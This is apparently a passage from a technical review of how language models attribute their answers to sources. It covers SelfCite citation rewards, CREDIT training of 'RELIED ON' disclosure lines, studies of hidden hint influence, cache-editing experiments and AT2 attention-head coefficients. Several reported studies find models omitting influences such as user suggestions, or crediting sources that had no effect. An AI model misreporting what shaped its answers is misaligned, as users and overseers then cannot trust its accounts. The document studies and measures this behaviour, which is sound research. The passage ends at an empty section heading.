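Training a model to answer correctly doesn't seem to improve its citations. Khan and Bhuyan ran the planted-word test on three search agents that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by rewarding correct final answers. When every model received the same five passages, the agents' rates were within 4.3 percentage points of the original model's, and one agent was slightly worse on all four datasets. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

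Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, reward the citations themselves, using ablation. After the model writes a statement and cites some sentences *E* for it, they compute two quantities with the same model:

probability drop = log p(statement | all sentences) − log p(statement | all except *E*)

probability hold = log p(statement | only *E*) − log p(statement | all sentences)

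These are comprehensiveness and sufficiency on log-probabilities, with the sign of sufficiency reversed. A large drop means that the cited text was necessary, and a hold near zero or above means that it was sufficient. The full-context term cancels when the two are added:

reward = log p(statement | only *E*) − log p(statement | all except *E*)

Computing the reward takes two runs of the model for each set of citations and no human labels. Chuang and colleagues first used it without training. For each statement, they sampled ten alternative citations, 4.8 of them distinct on average, and kept the one with the highest reward. They left the statement unchanged.

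They then trained the model to produce the better citations directly. They used SimPO, a method that raises the probability of a preferred response relative to another. For each of 2,000 document-question pairs, the preferred response was the original with improved citations, and the other was the original itself. They started from LongCite-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had trained on 45,000 examples with citations.

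The benchmark, LongBench-Cite, covers five tasks with long documents. GPT-4o judges whether the cited sentences support each statement and whether every cited sentence is relevant. The F1 score combines the two judgments and is out of 100.

| Method | F1 | Average citation length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| Best of ten citations | 77.5 | 93.4 |
| SimPO training | 77.9 | 105.7 |
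| SimPO training, then best of ten | 79.1 | 94.7 |
| ContextCite with 256 ablations | 68.9 | 100.8 |

The training barely changed answer correctness (69.6 before and 69.8 after). A version that used 11,000 citations generated by ContextCite instead of the 45,000 annotated examples reached 71.5 after both steps, so the method also works without annotated citations, though less well.

### Faithful citing or sufficient evidence?

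Chuang and colleagues say their method teaches the model contributive attribution, since the reward measures how the model's own probabilities change when text is removed.

| Cited passages | Drop | Hold | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 | −0.05 | 1.05 |
| B | 0.02 | −1.17 | −1.15 |
| A and B | 1.28 | −0.01 | 1.27 |
| A, B and C | 1.50 | 0.00 | 1.50 |

The reward is much higher for citing the council notice than for citing the biography, as it should be. But like comprehensiveness, it is higher still for citing everything, because the formula has no length penalty. Chuang and colleagues therefore exclude citations of more than 384 tokens unless they consist of a single sentence. In training, they also add random nearby citations to the rejected response when it cites less than the preferred one, so that the model can't improve just by citing more. Without this adjustment, the average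 citation across the whole benchmark grew from 105.7 to 152.9 tokens, and F1 on HotpotQA fell from 71.5 to 60.5, below the untrained model's 64.1. So the citations are precise partly because of these restrictions, not only because of ablation.

Sufficiency matters more when evidence is redundant. If the context contains two copies of the council notice, citing one gives a drop near zero, so that citation beats a citation of the biography only because the copy is sufficient on its own. Either copy would get nearly the same reward, even if the model had read the date from only one of them. Citing both would get a higher reward than citing either one. That is sensible if the aim is to list the evidence, but it doesn't show which copy the model used.

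The reward also barely separates one citation from another when the model already knows the answer. The statement is then likely with or without the cited text, so every citation gets a reward near zero, and the best of ten may be best by a tiny margin. When Abbas and colleagues computed the drop and the hold for their claims, the two quantities only weakly predicted whether a claim came from memory or from the passages, with average scores of 0.59 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. They didn't test a model trained with the reward.

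An ablation on HotpotQA tested the two parts of the reward for choosing the best of ten candidates. The drop (necessity) alone raised F1 from 64.1 to 66.6, the hold (sufficiency) alone raised it to 67.0, and the two together raised it to 68.8. Sufficiency therefore helped at least as much as necessity, but F1 measures support, so this comparison can't show which part makes citations more faithful.

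The same problem affects the headline result. The rise from 73.8 to 79.1 shows that the trained model cites supporting sentences more accurately, which helps a reader check an answer. It doesn't show that removing those sentences changes the answer more. ContextCite, which chooses citations by their estimated ablation effects, scored lower than LongCite-8B did before any training with the reward. Chuang and colleagues attribute this to ContextCite having to estimate every sentence's importance from scratch, but a benchmark that scores support may also undervalue a method that selects sentences by their effect on the answer.

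Both responses in a training pair contain the same statements, so the training teaches the model to choose different citations for a statement it has already written. This could still make the citations more faithful if the model learns to predict which sentences its answer depends on. Chuang and colleagues could test this by computing the probability drop for citations on new prompts before and after training, with the number of cited tokens held fixed.

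## Can a model say what its answer depended on?

The SelfCite experiments did not settle whether better citations identify the text that changed an answer. In a self-report, a model can state directly which text did. If it writes that it would not have answered 1934 without the council notice, anyone who can rerun the model can test this by removing the notice and asking the question again.

A model's statement of what its answer depended on can omit a source that changed the answer, or credit a source that made no difference. A test that covers only influential sources misses the second error, so a model that credited everything would pass. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) count both errors in *Did the Model Use That?*. They give a model a question along with information that points to one answer, such as a user's remark that they think the answer is X but aren't sure. The prompt also tells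 the model to end with a line beginning "RELIED ON:", followed by any information its answer depends on or "none".

### Labeling influence by asking again

Suppose a user asks when the Tellmouth Bridge opened and adds that it was probably 1934, and the model answers 1934. Zhou and colleagues ask the model the same question four more times without the remark and count how many of the new answers are also 1934.

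| Answer with the remark | Answers of 1934 without it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 0 or 1 of 4 | influential |
| 1934 | 2 of 4 | unscored |
| 1934 | 3 or 4 of 4 | non-influential |
| another year | any number | non-influential |

The unscored middle is small, at about 1 to 6 percent of cases with user suggestions.

This is ablation with a coarser measurement, because the model answers again and the label records only whether the answer changed. The label doesn't count changes in wording or modest changes in probability, both of which affect a leave-one-out effect. If the remark raised the probability of 1934 from 0.75 to 0.99, the leave-one-out effect would be 0.28, but the label would be "non-influential" about 74 percent of the time. Zhou and colleagues accept this limit and use "non-influential" to mean only that they measured no change in the answer.

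Labels based on four samples are also somewhat noisy. If the model would say 1934 half the time on its own, the answer has a 31 percent chance of getting each label and a 38 percent chance of getting none. Such cases seem uncommon, because 97 to 98 percent of the labels stayed the same when the researchers simulated drawing the four answers again.

To score the "RELIED ON" lines against these labels, they use balanced accuracy:

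balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential cases credited + share of non-influential cases not credited)

A model that always credits the information scores 1 on the cases where it was influential and 0 on the rest, which average to 0.50. A model that never credits it also averages 0.50, as does random guessing. Plain accuracy would overrate a model that never credits the information. If only one case in five were influential, writing "none" every time would be right in four cases out of five.

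### Eleven commercial models

Zhou and colleagues tested eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 1,708 questions, about half of them trivia and half built around common misconceptions. They call these frontier models, although some are small and cheap. Each model saw every question once with a correct suggestion and once with a wrong one. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.66.

| Model | Credited influential suggestions | Credited non-influential suggestions | Balanced accuracy |
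|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Nine of the eleven models disclosed an influential suggestion in only 1 to 31 percent of cases. The other two, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5, disclosed more but also credited many suggestions that had no effect. A wrong suggestion influenced the answer to only 0.6 to 5.9 percent of the trivia questions and 3.1 to 11.8 percent of the misconception questions, so each model's disclosure rate is based on 126 to 396 cases.

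A model's score on user suggestions is a poor guide to its score on other kinds of information. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.53 on suggestions but 0.96 when the answer came from an answer key in the system prompt, the developer's instructions that precede the conversation. When the system prompt held a neutral note with the same content, the model credited the note almost every time, whether or not the note had affected the answer, and its score fell to 0.52.

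Some of the missing disclosures may be in the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that when a hint had influenced an open-weight model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 87.8 percent of the time and the visible answer 32.8 percent. In about 55 percent of these cases, only the reasoning mentioned it. The study searched for keywords related to the hint, so it counted a passing mention the same as an admission of influence.

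### Forecasts that change while the reasoning doesn't

A model's reasoning can mention a source without reflecting how much the source affected its answer. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, 2026) tested this with Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to predict news events. The model reads retrieved news articles in its prompt and writes out its reasoning before stating a probability.

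For 354 questions, they removed one article at a time, which gave 1,303 pairs of full and reduced prompts. They averaged the stated probability over three responses to each prompt and took the difference as the change in the forecast. For the reasoning, they measured how similar the texts were and corrected for ordinary variation:

change in reasoning = similarity(full, full) − similarity(full, reduced)

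The first term compares reasoning texts the model wrote for the same full prompt. A result of zero means removing the article changed the text no more than sampling again would.

The rank correlation between the two changes was only 0.215. In 107 (23 percent) of the 460 removals that moved the forecast by more than 5 percentage points, the reasoning changed no more than it would by chance.

The 23 percent is a rough figure because it rests on only three randomly sampled responses per prompt. If the stated probability varied with a standard deviation of 10 points between responses to the same prompt, two averages of three would differ by more than 5 points over half the time, even if the article had no effect. In those cases, unchanged reasoning would be correct. The opposite error is also possible, because the similarity score counts any new wording as a response to the missing article.

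When Sarfati and colleagues inserted a fabricated article instead, the model disclosed the article's influence much more often. It changed its forecast and cited the article on 81.2 percent of 489 questions, and changed its forecast without mentioning the article on only 2.5 percent. The researchers warn against comparing this rate directly with the 23 percent because the denominators differ.

They also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and estimates whether a forecast will prove correct. Changes in the probe's output had a rank correlation of 0.565 with changes in the forecast. That figure covers both removals and fabricated articles, while the 0.215 for the reasoning covers only removals, so the gap between probe and reasoning may be smaller than it looks.

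The link may be weak partly because the reasoning contributes little to the forecast. A 32-billion-parameter version gave its usual answer on 67 percent of the test questions when made to answer immediately.

### Rewriting one line

Zhou and colleagues' method, CREDIT, directly trains a model to write the final line. They collect the model's own responses to training questions and label each piece of information as influential or not by asking again without it. They then replace only the "RELIED ON" line, leaving the model's reasoning and answer unchanged. If the information was influential, they name it in the new line and add "I would not have given this answer without it". Otherwise they write "none". No human labels the examples.

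The model then trains on the edited responses for one pass, with up to two non-influential examples for each influential one. Each of the three main models had 23,000 to 38,000 examples, covering user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. The results for user suggestions are below, and the last column covers only answers that agree with the suggestion.

| Model | 105 trivia questions | 1,708 questions | 1,708 questions, agreeing answers, after training |
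|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.86 | 0.53 → 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.69 → 0.81 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 → 0.87 | 0.53 → 0.80 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 → 0.85 | 0.59 → 0.79 | 0.71 |

The middle column uses the same questions as the test of commercial models, so it is the fairer comparison. In that column, all four trained models beat the best commercial score of 0.66.

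The last column matters most to a reader. Anyone can see whether an answer matches a suggestion, and a rule that credits the suggestion whenever they match scores 0.76 to 0.89 without any training, because a model rarely gives a particular wrong answer unless someone suggests it. On the 1,708 questions, the rule beat CREDIT for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, scoring 0.87 against 0.80. Among answers that match the suggestion, the rule always scores 0.50, so any score above that reflects information the reader didn't already have. CREDIT scores 0.69 to 0.75 there, which is a gain, but a smaller one than you would expect from the headline figures.

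The gain comes from the labels. Qwen3-8B stayed at 0.50 when it trained on lines taken from random other examples, so learning the format isn't enough. The untrained model scored 0.51 when told to name information only if its answer would change without it. When the acknowledgment was put in the reasoning instead of the final line, the reasoning reached 0.74, but the final line stayed at 0.50.

After training, Qwen3-8B still misreported what its answer depended on in 339 of 2,121 responses. In 197 it omitted information that had affected the answer, and in 142 it credited information that had not. In one omission, a user suggested that Patrick Duffy played J.R. Ewing in *Dallas*. The model answered J.R. Ewing and wrote "none" for the information it had used, though it had said Bobby Ewing all four times without the suggestion. Of the 142 false credits, 139 were for information that agreed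 with the answer. False credits were more common when three of the four answers without the information matched (40 percent) than when all four did (16 percent), so the model's report is less reliable when it is unsure of the answer.

### Other types of information

| Information (Qwen3-8B, 105 questions) | Untrained | Trained on user suggestions only | Trained on four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggestion | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
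| Tool output | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Question metadata (never in training) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Claimed expertise (never in training) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| System-prompt note (never in training) | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Training on user suggestions alone made the model's reports worse for other types of information. The model learned to report either the user's suggestion or nothing, and on the validation questions it wrote "none" in 63 of 75 cases where a tool output had influenced the answer. Training on four types fixed this and also improved reports on two types the model had not seen in training, though not on system-prompt notes. When the researchers reworded the information, the gains on those two types shrank to 0.04 for metadata and 0.08 for claimed expertise.

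The result closest to the bridge question uses FaithEval, a set of science questions with passages that argue for a wrong answer. Untrained Qwen3-8B credited the passage with influencing its answer in 98 percent of the cases where it did and 65 percent of the cases where it did not, for a balanced accuracy of 0.66. Training on four types raised balanced accuracy to between 0.77 and 0.84 over three runs, mostly because the model credited the passage less often when it had no influence. Training on suggestions alone lowered balanced accuracy to 0.56.

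Prompts with two conflicting sources are harder. Qwen3-8B's score on these rose from 0.64 to 0.75. But when another AI's answer was the influential source, the trained Qwen models credited it in only 8 to 9 percent of cases.

Rerunning the model without the information is still more accurate than a self-report. One such rerun reproduced the four-answer labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, although this figure is somewhat optimistic because the rerun was one of the four answers. A self-report is therefore most useful when someone sees only a single response, or when removing the source would change the task, as with a tool output in the middle of an agent's work.

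### Predicting influence and disclosing it

A model may be able to predict what influenced its answer and still not mention it. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) insert a word or phrase into a question and check whether the model's decision changes. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. If adding "secretly" changes the answer to "to take credit", a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

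Supervised training taught their models to predict whether an insertion had changed the decision, and these yes-or-no predictions correlated with the truth at over 0.66. The models' explanations still left out the influential words. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded an explanation for mentioning the insertion only if it had changed the decision, raised the correlation between influence and mention from near zero to as much as 0.664. The correlation reached 0.691 on a dataset not used in training. Training on random words transferred only weakly to phrases expressing a user's opinion, and didn't transfer at all for Qwen3-8B.

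Zhou and colleagues tried a version of this reward on the "RELIED ON" line and got 0.51. About 79 percent of their training responses were non-influential, so always writing "none" earned most of the reward. They left out the balancing that Cheah and colleagues used and drew no conclusion about the original method.

A model could accurately report what influenced its answer without access to its own computation, because much of that influence is predictable from the input. For instance, a suggestion matters more on an obscure question. A classifier that saw only the question and the suggested answer ranked influential cases above non-influential ones 78 percent of the time. Adding the trained model's "RELIED ON" line raised this to 87 percent.

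In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) remove part of a prompt, such as a hint, and record whether the target model's answer changes and what it becomes. They train several models, including a copy of the target, to predict these outcomes. The copy generally predicted them better than the other models did, which Li and colleagues take as evidence of privileged access to its own internals. But the copy also has the same knowledge and gaps as the target, so it could do well by working out what it would answer without the hint.

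Other tests of self-explanation don't start from a source that an experimenter chose. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has a model propose an edit to its input that would change its own prediction, then runs the model on the edited input. Larger models more often proposed edits that worked, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a second model can better predict the first model's answers to similar questions after reading the first model's explanation, and finds that it can. Both results suggest that self-explanations carry information about behavior, but neither study checks whether a particular passage in the prompt affected the answer.

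### Rereading the document or reading stored information

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, tested how a model arrives at such a report. Four open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters each read a one-sentence document, answered a question about a simple fact, such as a capital or chemical symbol, and then labelled the source of the answer as "context" or "knowledge". After reading "The capital of France is Paris", a model answers "Paris" and labels the source "context". After an irrelevant sentence about snow, it gives the same answer and labels the source "knowledge".

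The model could reread the document when the second question arrives, compare its answer with what it learned in training, or read information it stored while answering. Storage is possible because a model caches the keys and values of every token it processes, and later tokens attend to them. The keys and values for the words "What is the capital of France?" depend on the document before them, although the words are always the same.

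Afendulev and colleagues tested whether models reread the document when reporting what their answer depended on. After the model had answered, they deleted the document's cache entries or replaced them with those of another document. No report changed in any of the four models, even though the models could quote the replacement document. On longer Wikipedia paragraphs, at least 98.4 percent of reports of "context" stayed the same after the edit.

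Next, they took two runs with the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the cache entries for the question and answer from one run to the other. Every report switched to match the run that supplied the entries, even though the recipient run's text was unchanged. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, 97.2 to 100 percent of reports switched. Comparing the answer with stored knowledge can't explain this, because the answer was the same in both runs.

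They then looked for the part of the cache that matters. At each layer they averaged the difference in values between runs with a supporting document and runs with an irrelevant one, and added or subtracted a multiple of it:

new value = old value ± α × average difference

With α = 3, this reversed 98.9 to 100 percent of the reports in the two smaller models, while random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1 percent. Making the change with α = 2 while the model was answering also switched the source of 71 and 51 percent of answers from the document to memory, and of 85 and 73 percent from memory to the document, against the instructions in the prompt.

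This is good evidence that the reports depend on information stored during answering. It also means that ablation can mislead, because deleting a document after the model has processed the question leaves that information in place.

The experiments don't show how often the reports are right, because the researchers kept only runs whose report matched the one they expected. The expected report also differs from an ablation label. The researchers chose facts that each model could give without the document, so removing "The capital of France is Paris" should leave the answer unchanged, and CREDIT's rule would label the document non-influential. Yet in at least 92 percent of runs with such a document, the model reported "context". Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that the stored information may record that a supporting document was available, that the model used it, or both. If it records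 only availability, these reports are wrong in the same way as CREDIT's false credits, nearly all of which went to information that agreed with the answer. If it records use, the models may have read "Paris" from the document even though they didn't need to, and the ablation label would miss that.

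## How can attention weights be trained to predict ablation effects?

Zhou and colleagues used ablation to label a model's reports and then trained the model on the corrected labels. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use ablation results to fit something much simpler than a language model, a coefficient for each attention head. Instead of averaging all heads equally, they choose the coefficients so that the weighted attention best predicts what happens when sources are removed. Their method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), needs ablations only to fit the coefficients, not to attribute new responses.

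### From attention weights to a predicted effect

AT2 starts with one number for each pair of head and source. It adds up the head's weights on the source's tokens, then averages the totals over the tokens of the response:

*a*ᵢₕ = (1 / response length) × Σ over response tokens, Σ over tokens of source *i*, of the weight in head *h*

Suppose one head gives the council notice 0.93 of its attention when the model chooses "1934" and 0.28 when it chooses each of the other four words. If each word is one token, the notice's average share of this head's attention is (0.93 + 4 × 0.28) / 5 = 0.41. The average hides most of the difference between the word that depended on the notice and the words that didn't.

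The attribution score of source *i* is a weighted sum over heads:

τᵢ = Σ θₕ *a*ᵢₕ

where θₕ is the coefficient of head *h*. There is one coefficient per head, which makes 1,024 for Llama-3.1-8B. Coefficients can be negative, so AT2 can give a source a negative score, which average attention cannot do. To predict the result of an ablation, AT2 adds up the scores of the sources that remain, just as the LDS does.

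Since the method only adds, a sentence's score is exactly the sum of its tokens' scores. Cohen-Wang and colleagues always fit the coefficients with single tokens as sources and find that they also work well for sentences, perhaps partly because of this property. The property depends on summing the weights within a source, whereas *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026), a similar method for regions of an image, averages them.

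### Three heads and the bridge question

Suppose the model in the bridge example has only three heads, which divide their attention among the passages like this:

| Head | A (council notice) | B (biography) | C (walking guide) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The last row contains the attention shares from the earlier examples, which rank the walking guide first, so equal coefficients pick passage C. Coefficients of (1, 0, 0) ignore heads 2 and 3 and give scores of 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27, which rank the passages in the same order as their leave-one-out effects. The top-1 drop rises from 0.01 to 1.10.

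The LDS rises from 0.57 to 0.98. The only remaining mistake is that the scores of B and C sum to 0.59, more than A's 0.41, although the answer is much more likely with A alone than with B and C together. Giving all three passages the same positive score would produce an LDS of 0.88, so the top-1 drop is better evidence that the new coefficients identify the right passage.

### Fitting the coefficients

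Coefficients like (1, 0, 0) have to be learned, because we don't know in advance which head is useful. For each training prompt, Cohen-Wang and colleagues run random ablations of the kind they use for the LDS and, as in ContextCite, convert the probability of the response to log-odds. For long sentences, the log-odds nearly equal the log-probability because the probability of the whole sentence is tiny. For a short answer that the model is almost sure of, the conversion undoes the saturation of the probability near 1.

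They then choose the coefficients that minimize

loss = − average over prompts of the Pearson correlation between [log-odds under each ablation] and [sum of the scores of the sources kept]

With all eight combinations of bridge passages, equal coefficients give a correlation of 0.32 and (1, 0, 0) gives 0.77. Coefficients of (1, −¼, −¼), which subtract a quarter of heads 2 and 3, raise it to 0.93. The new scores are 0.40, 0.18 and −0.08, so the notice stands out clearly. But the LDS falls from 0.98 to 0.90, because ranking gives tiny differences, such as whether adding the guide helps slightly, as much weight as the large difference the notice makes. The training objective is therefore close to the LDS but not identical to it.

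A Pearson correlation doesn't change if all the predictions are doubled or shifted by a constant. This suits training on many prompts, because a squared-error loss would give most of the influence to long responses, whose log-odds vary the most. The disadvantage is that the scores don't predict the size of an ablation effect in any unit, and training doesn't make them comparable between responses. AT2 scores can rank the sources of one response, but a user can't apply ContextCite's threshold, a change in probability by a factor of two, to them.

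Fitting the coefficients to a single prompt would not work. The coefficients (7.7, −11.8, 7.6) reproduce the effects of the bridge passages with a correlation above 0.99, but head 3, which attends mostly to the walking guide, gets nearly the same coefficient as head 1. Suppose the answer to another prompt is in passage B, and the attention shares for passages A, B and C are (0.30, 0.42, 0.28) in head 1, (0.10, 0.30, 0.60) in head 2 and (0.20, 0.20, 0.60) in head 3. The plain coefficients (1, 0, 0) correctly give B the highest score. The overfitted ones give A the highest score, with 2.65 for A, 1.21 for B and −0.36 for C.

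A model with a thousand heads has even more ways to fit one prompt by accident, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues use 2,000 prompts with 32 random ablations each. Training starts with equal coefficients, which is the same as average attention, and runs for 1,000 steps of Adam, a standard optimization algorithm. Each step draws 512 prompts, picks one sentence from each response at random, and adjusts the coefficients to better predict the probabilities of those sentences. The steps use only recorded attention weights and probabilities, so the language model doesn't have to run again.

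For a context of 1,000 tokens, 32 ablations are far too few to estimate a separate effect for each token. AT2 can still learn from them because it uses all 64,000 ablations together to estimate only one coefficient per head. Other researchers had already trained fast substitutes for slow explanation methods. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention a 2021 method by Jethani and colleagues that trains a network to approximate Shapley values. Such methods usually need a separate network that reads the input, whereas AT2 needs only a list of coefficients.

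### When the training pays off

The 64,000 runs are the largest part of AT2's computation. Fitting a separate linear model to 32 ablations of each response takes 32 runs per response, so AT2 uses less computation after about 2,000 responses if the prompts are of similar length. If each response needs 256 ablations, AT2 uses less after about 250 responses. A company that answers thousands of questions a day would reach either number quickly, but a researcher studying a few dozen responses would need fewer runs to ablate them directly.

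Each language model needs its own coefficients, since head 4 in layer 19 of one model is unrelated to the same head in another. Cohen-Wang's documentation for the *AT2* software package links to trained coefficients for several popular models, so users of those models can skip the training.

### Tests on documents and on reasoning

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on context attribution, using Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and on what they call thought attribution, using DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B. Thought attribution means identifying which parts of the reasoning a model wrote before its answer influenced that answer. When there was also a context, they included it among the sources.

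| Task | Dataset | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Context | CNN DailyMail | summarizes a news article in up to three sentences |
| Context | Hotpot QA | combines facts from several short documents |
| Context | Natural Questions | answers a Google query from a Wikipedia article |
| Context | MS MARCO | answers a Bing query from passages of web pages |
| Thought | DROP | reasons about numbers and events in a paragraph |
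| Thought | Global Opinions QA | answers survey questions on world affairs |

The evaluation used 400 examples from each dataset, with each sentence of the response attributed separately. The top-5 drop and the LDS were measured once with tokens as sources and once with sentences. The comparison included average attention, the gradient norm, and a linear model fitted to 32, 64, 128 or 256 ablations of the same prompt.

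AT2 consistently beat average attention and the gradient norm on both tasks. It performed about as well as the linear models fitted to many ablations, although it used no ablations on the test prompts. This was also true of Phi-3.5-mini, on which average attention did badly. Coefficients trained on a general collection of instructions or exam problems did about as well as those trained on the dataset being tested.

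Beating average attention is the least surprising of these results, because average attention is AT2 with equal coefficients, and any useful training should improve on it. Matching the linear models is stronger evidence, because those models are fitted to the effects of ablation on the particular response. But matching them means less for single tokens, where a linear model has to estimate hundreds or thousands of weights from at most 256 ablations and can do so only if very few tokens matter.

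One of their examples suggests that this can fail. Phi-3.5-mini was asked which of two magazines, *Right On!* or *Castle of Frankenstein*, ended first. AT2's high scores all fell at the start of the entry on *Right On!*. The linear model fitted to 256 ablations had high scores in more than twenty places, many of them in entries on other magazines. Some of that spread may be real, since the question involves a comparison, but much of it could be noise. In such cases, matching the linear model doesn't show that AT2 is accurate. Comparing AT2 with the linear model is more convincing for sentences, because there are far fewer effects to estimate.

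AT2 and the linear model agree better on other examples. When Llama-3.1-8B answered that Roissy Airport connects to Paris and cities in France and Belgium, both gave high scores to the phrase about Belgium, while average attention also highlighted unrelated text about an airline. In the football question from earlier, their scores were similar and concentrated on tokens related to the sentence about Rackers' field goals. Average attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

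AT2's thought attributions identify only the last step in how an answer was produced. Asked how important it is that religious minorities can practice freely, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B answered that this fosters "social harmony, economic diversity, and political stability". AT2 correctly gave high scores to the places in the reasoning where the model had already written the same list, but those scores don't show how the list got into the reasoning. Similarly, if a passage supplied a date to the reasoning, both ablation and AT2 may give the passage little credit for the date in the answer, as with a response sentence that only repeats an earlier one.

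### Where the useful heads are

In the football example, the head with the highest coefficient attends to tokens that are clearly relevant to the sentence, while the head whose coefficient is closest to zero attends to seemingly unrelated ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found no consistent pattern across models. The large coefficients are concentrated in the middle layers for Phi-3.5-mini but spread more evenly over the whole network for Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B.

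This may partly explain why average attention works better on some models than others. If the useful heads sit in a few layers, a plain average gives most of its weight to heads that carry little information about influence. This is a guess, since there are only three models and no direct test. A coefficient's size is also an imperfect measure of a head's usefulness. A head that puts most of its attention on the first token of the prompt has only small weights left for the passages, so it needs a large coefficient to contribute as much as other heads.

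### Running time

AT2 only needs to multiply the attention weights the model computed while writing the response by the coefficients and add up the results. But fast implementations of attention, such as FlashAttention, never store the full table of weights, so AT2 has to recompute the ones it needs from the model's hidden states, the internal representations at each position. The system can save these while it generates the response.

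Cohen-Wang and colleagues timed both versions with Llama-3.1-8B on Hotpot QA, using one A100 graphics processor. The version that recomputes the attention weights took less than half as long as a forward pass (an ordinary run of the model) and an eighth as long as a backward pass. It is faster partly because AT2 needs only the attention from the response to the sources, while a forward pass also computes attention among the context tokens and runs the feed-forward layers.

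The gradient norm takes longer than AT2 and was less accurate in these tests, so there is little reason to prefer it except that it needs no training. Liu and colleagues' approximations to leave-one-out are a more serious alternative because they also need no training and run much faster than full ablation, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues didn't include them in the tests.

### Removing passages to improve answers

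Language models often do worse when the relevant text is surrounded by a lot of irrelevant text, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues used AT2 to remove some of the irrelevant text. On HotpotQA, where two passages contain the facts needed for the answer, the model first answers with all the passages in the prompt. AT2 then scores each passage by its estimated effect on that answer, and the model answers again using only the *k* highest-scored passages.

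Answer quality was measured as the F1 score of the short final answer against the correct one, averaged over 4,000 validation questions. Giving the model only the two relevant passages raised the score substantially, and this is the upper limit for this kind of selection. Keeping the passages that AT2 scored highest also improved the answers, more than selecting passages with average attention or with a linear model fitted to 32 ablations. The linear model also needed 32 runs before the second answer.

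This is good evidence that AT2 is useful, but weaker evidence that it predicts ablation effects accurately, because the two aims can conflict. Suppose the model's first answer is wrong because it relied on an irrelevant passage. An accurate contributive score would rank that passage first, and the second answer would rely on the same misleading text. An attributor that favored passages relevant to the question would improve the answers more but describe the model's behavior less accurately. So AT2's lead over the linear model here doesn't show that its scores are closer to the ablation effects. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used coefficients trained on HotpotQA for this experiment, and these may favor heads that usually attend to the relevant passages in this dataset, even when the model misuses those passages.

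### Two things the coefficients cannot fix

Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights capture only first-order effects and so leave out interactions between parts of the input. Suppose the context contains two copies of the council notice, and the answer has a probability of 0.90 with at least one copy and 0.30 with neither, a gap of 3.04 in log-odds. If each copy is kept with probability one half, a given copy matters only when the other is missing, so its average effect is 1.52. Training on random ablations therefore leads AT2 to give both copies positive scores, although the leave-one-out effect of each is zero. Most users would probably prefer AT2's scores. But scores of 1.52 each wrongly imply that removing one copy will lower the answer's probability, because additive scores can't express that either copy is enough.

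AT2 also uses only the attention from the response to the sources, so it can credit the walking guide for a date that the guide's tokens picked up from the notice. Training can give more weight to heads that tend to attend to the original source, but if no head does so on a given prompt, no choice of coefficients can credit the notice.

The other limit they name, noted earlier, is that attention weights reflect the whole predicted distribution and not only the word the model writes. In their example, a model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to "cat" and 0.4 to "dog" would probably attend to evidence for both. Suppose one passage favors "cat" and another favors "dog". When the model writes "cat", removing the first passage lowers the word's log-odds by 1 and removing the second raises them by 0.5. When it writes "dog", the two effects swap.

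AT2 gives the passages the same scores at that position in both cases, whatever its coefficients. The best compromise is to score the passages equally, which gives a correlation with the true effects of only 0.5 / √(2 × 1.25) = 0.32. The published tests may understate this problem because their models always wrote the most probable token, whereas a system that samples its words would sometimes write a second choice like "dog".

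Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude that more accurate scores may need features other than attention weights, and that these could cost more to compute.

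## Do trained attention-based attributors work beyond their training data?

Training AT2 takes about 64,000 model runs, which is worthwhile only if the coefficients also work on prompts unlike those in the training set. There is good evidence that they work on new kinds of questions and on sentences instead of tokens, but the evidence is mixed for conversations with dozens of turns, and there is hardly any for other models.

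### New datasets

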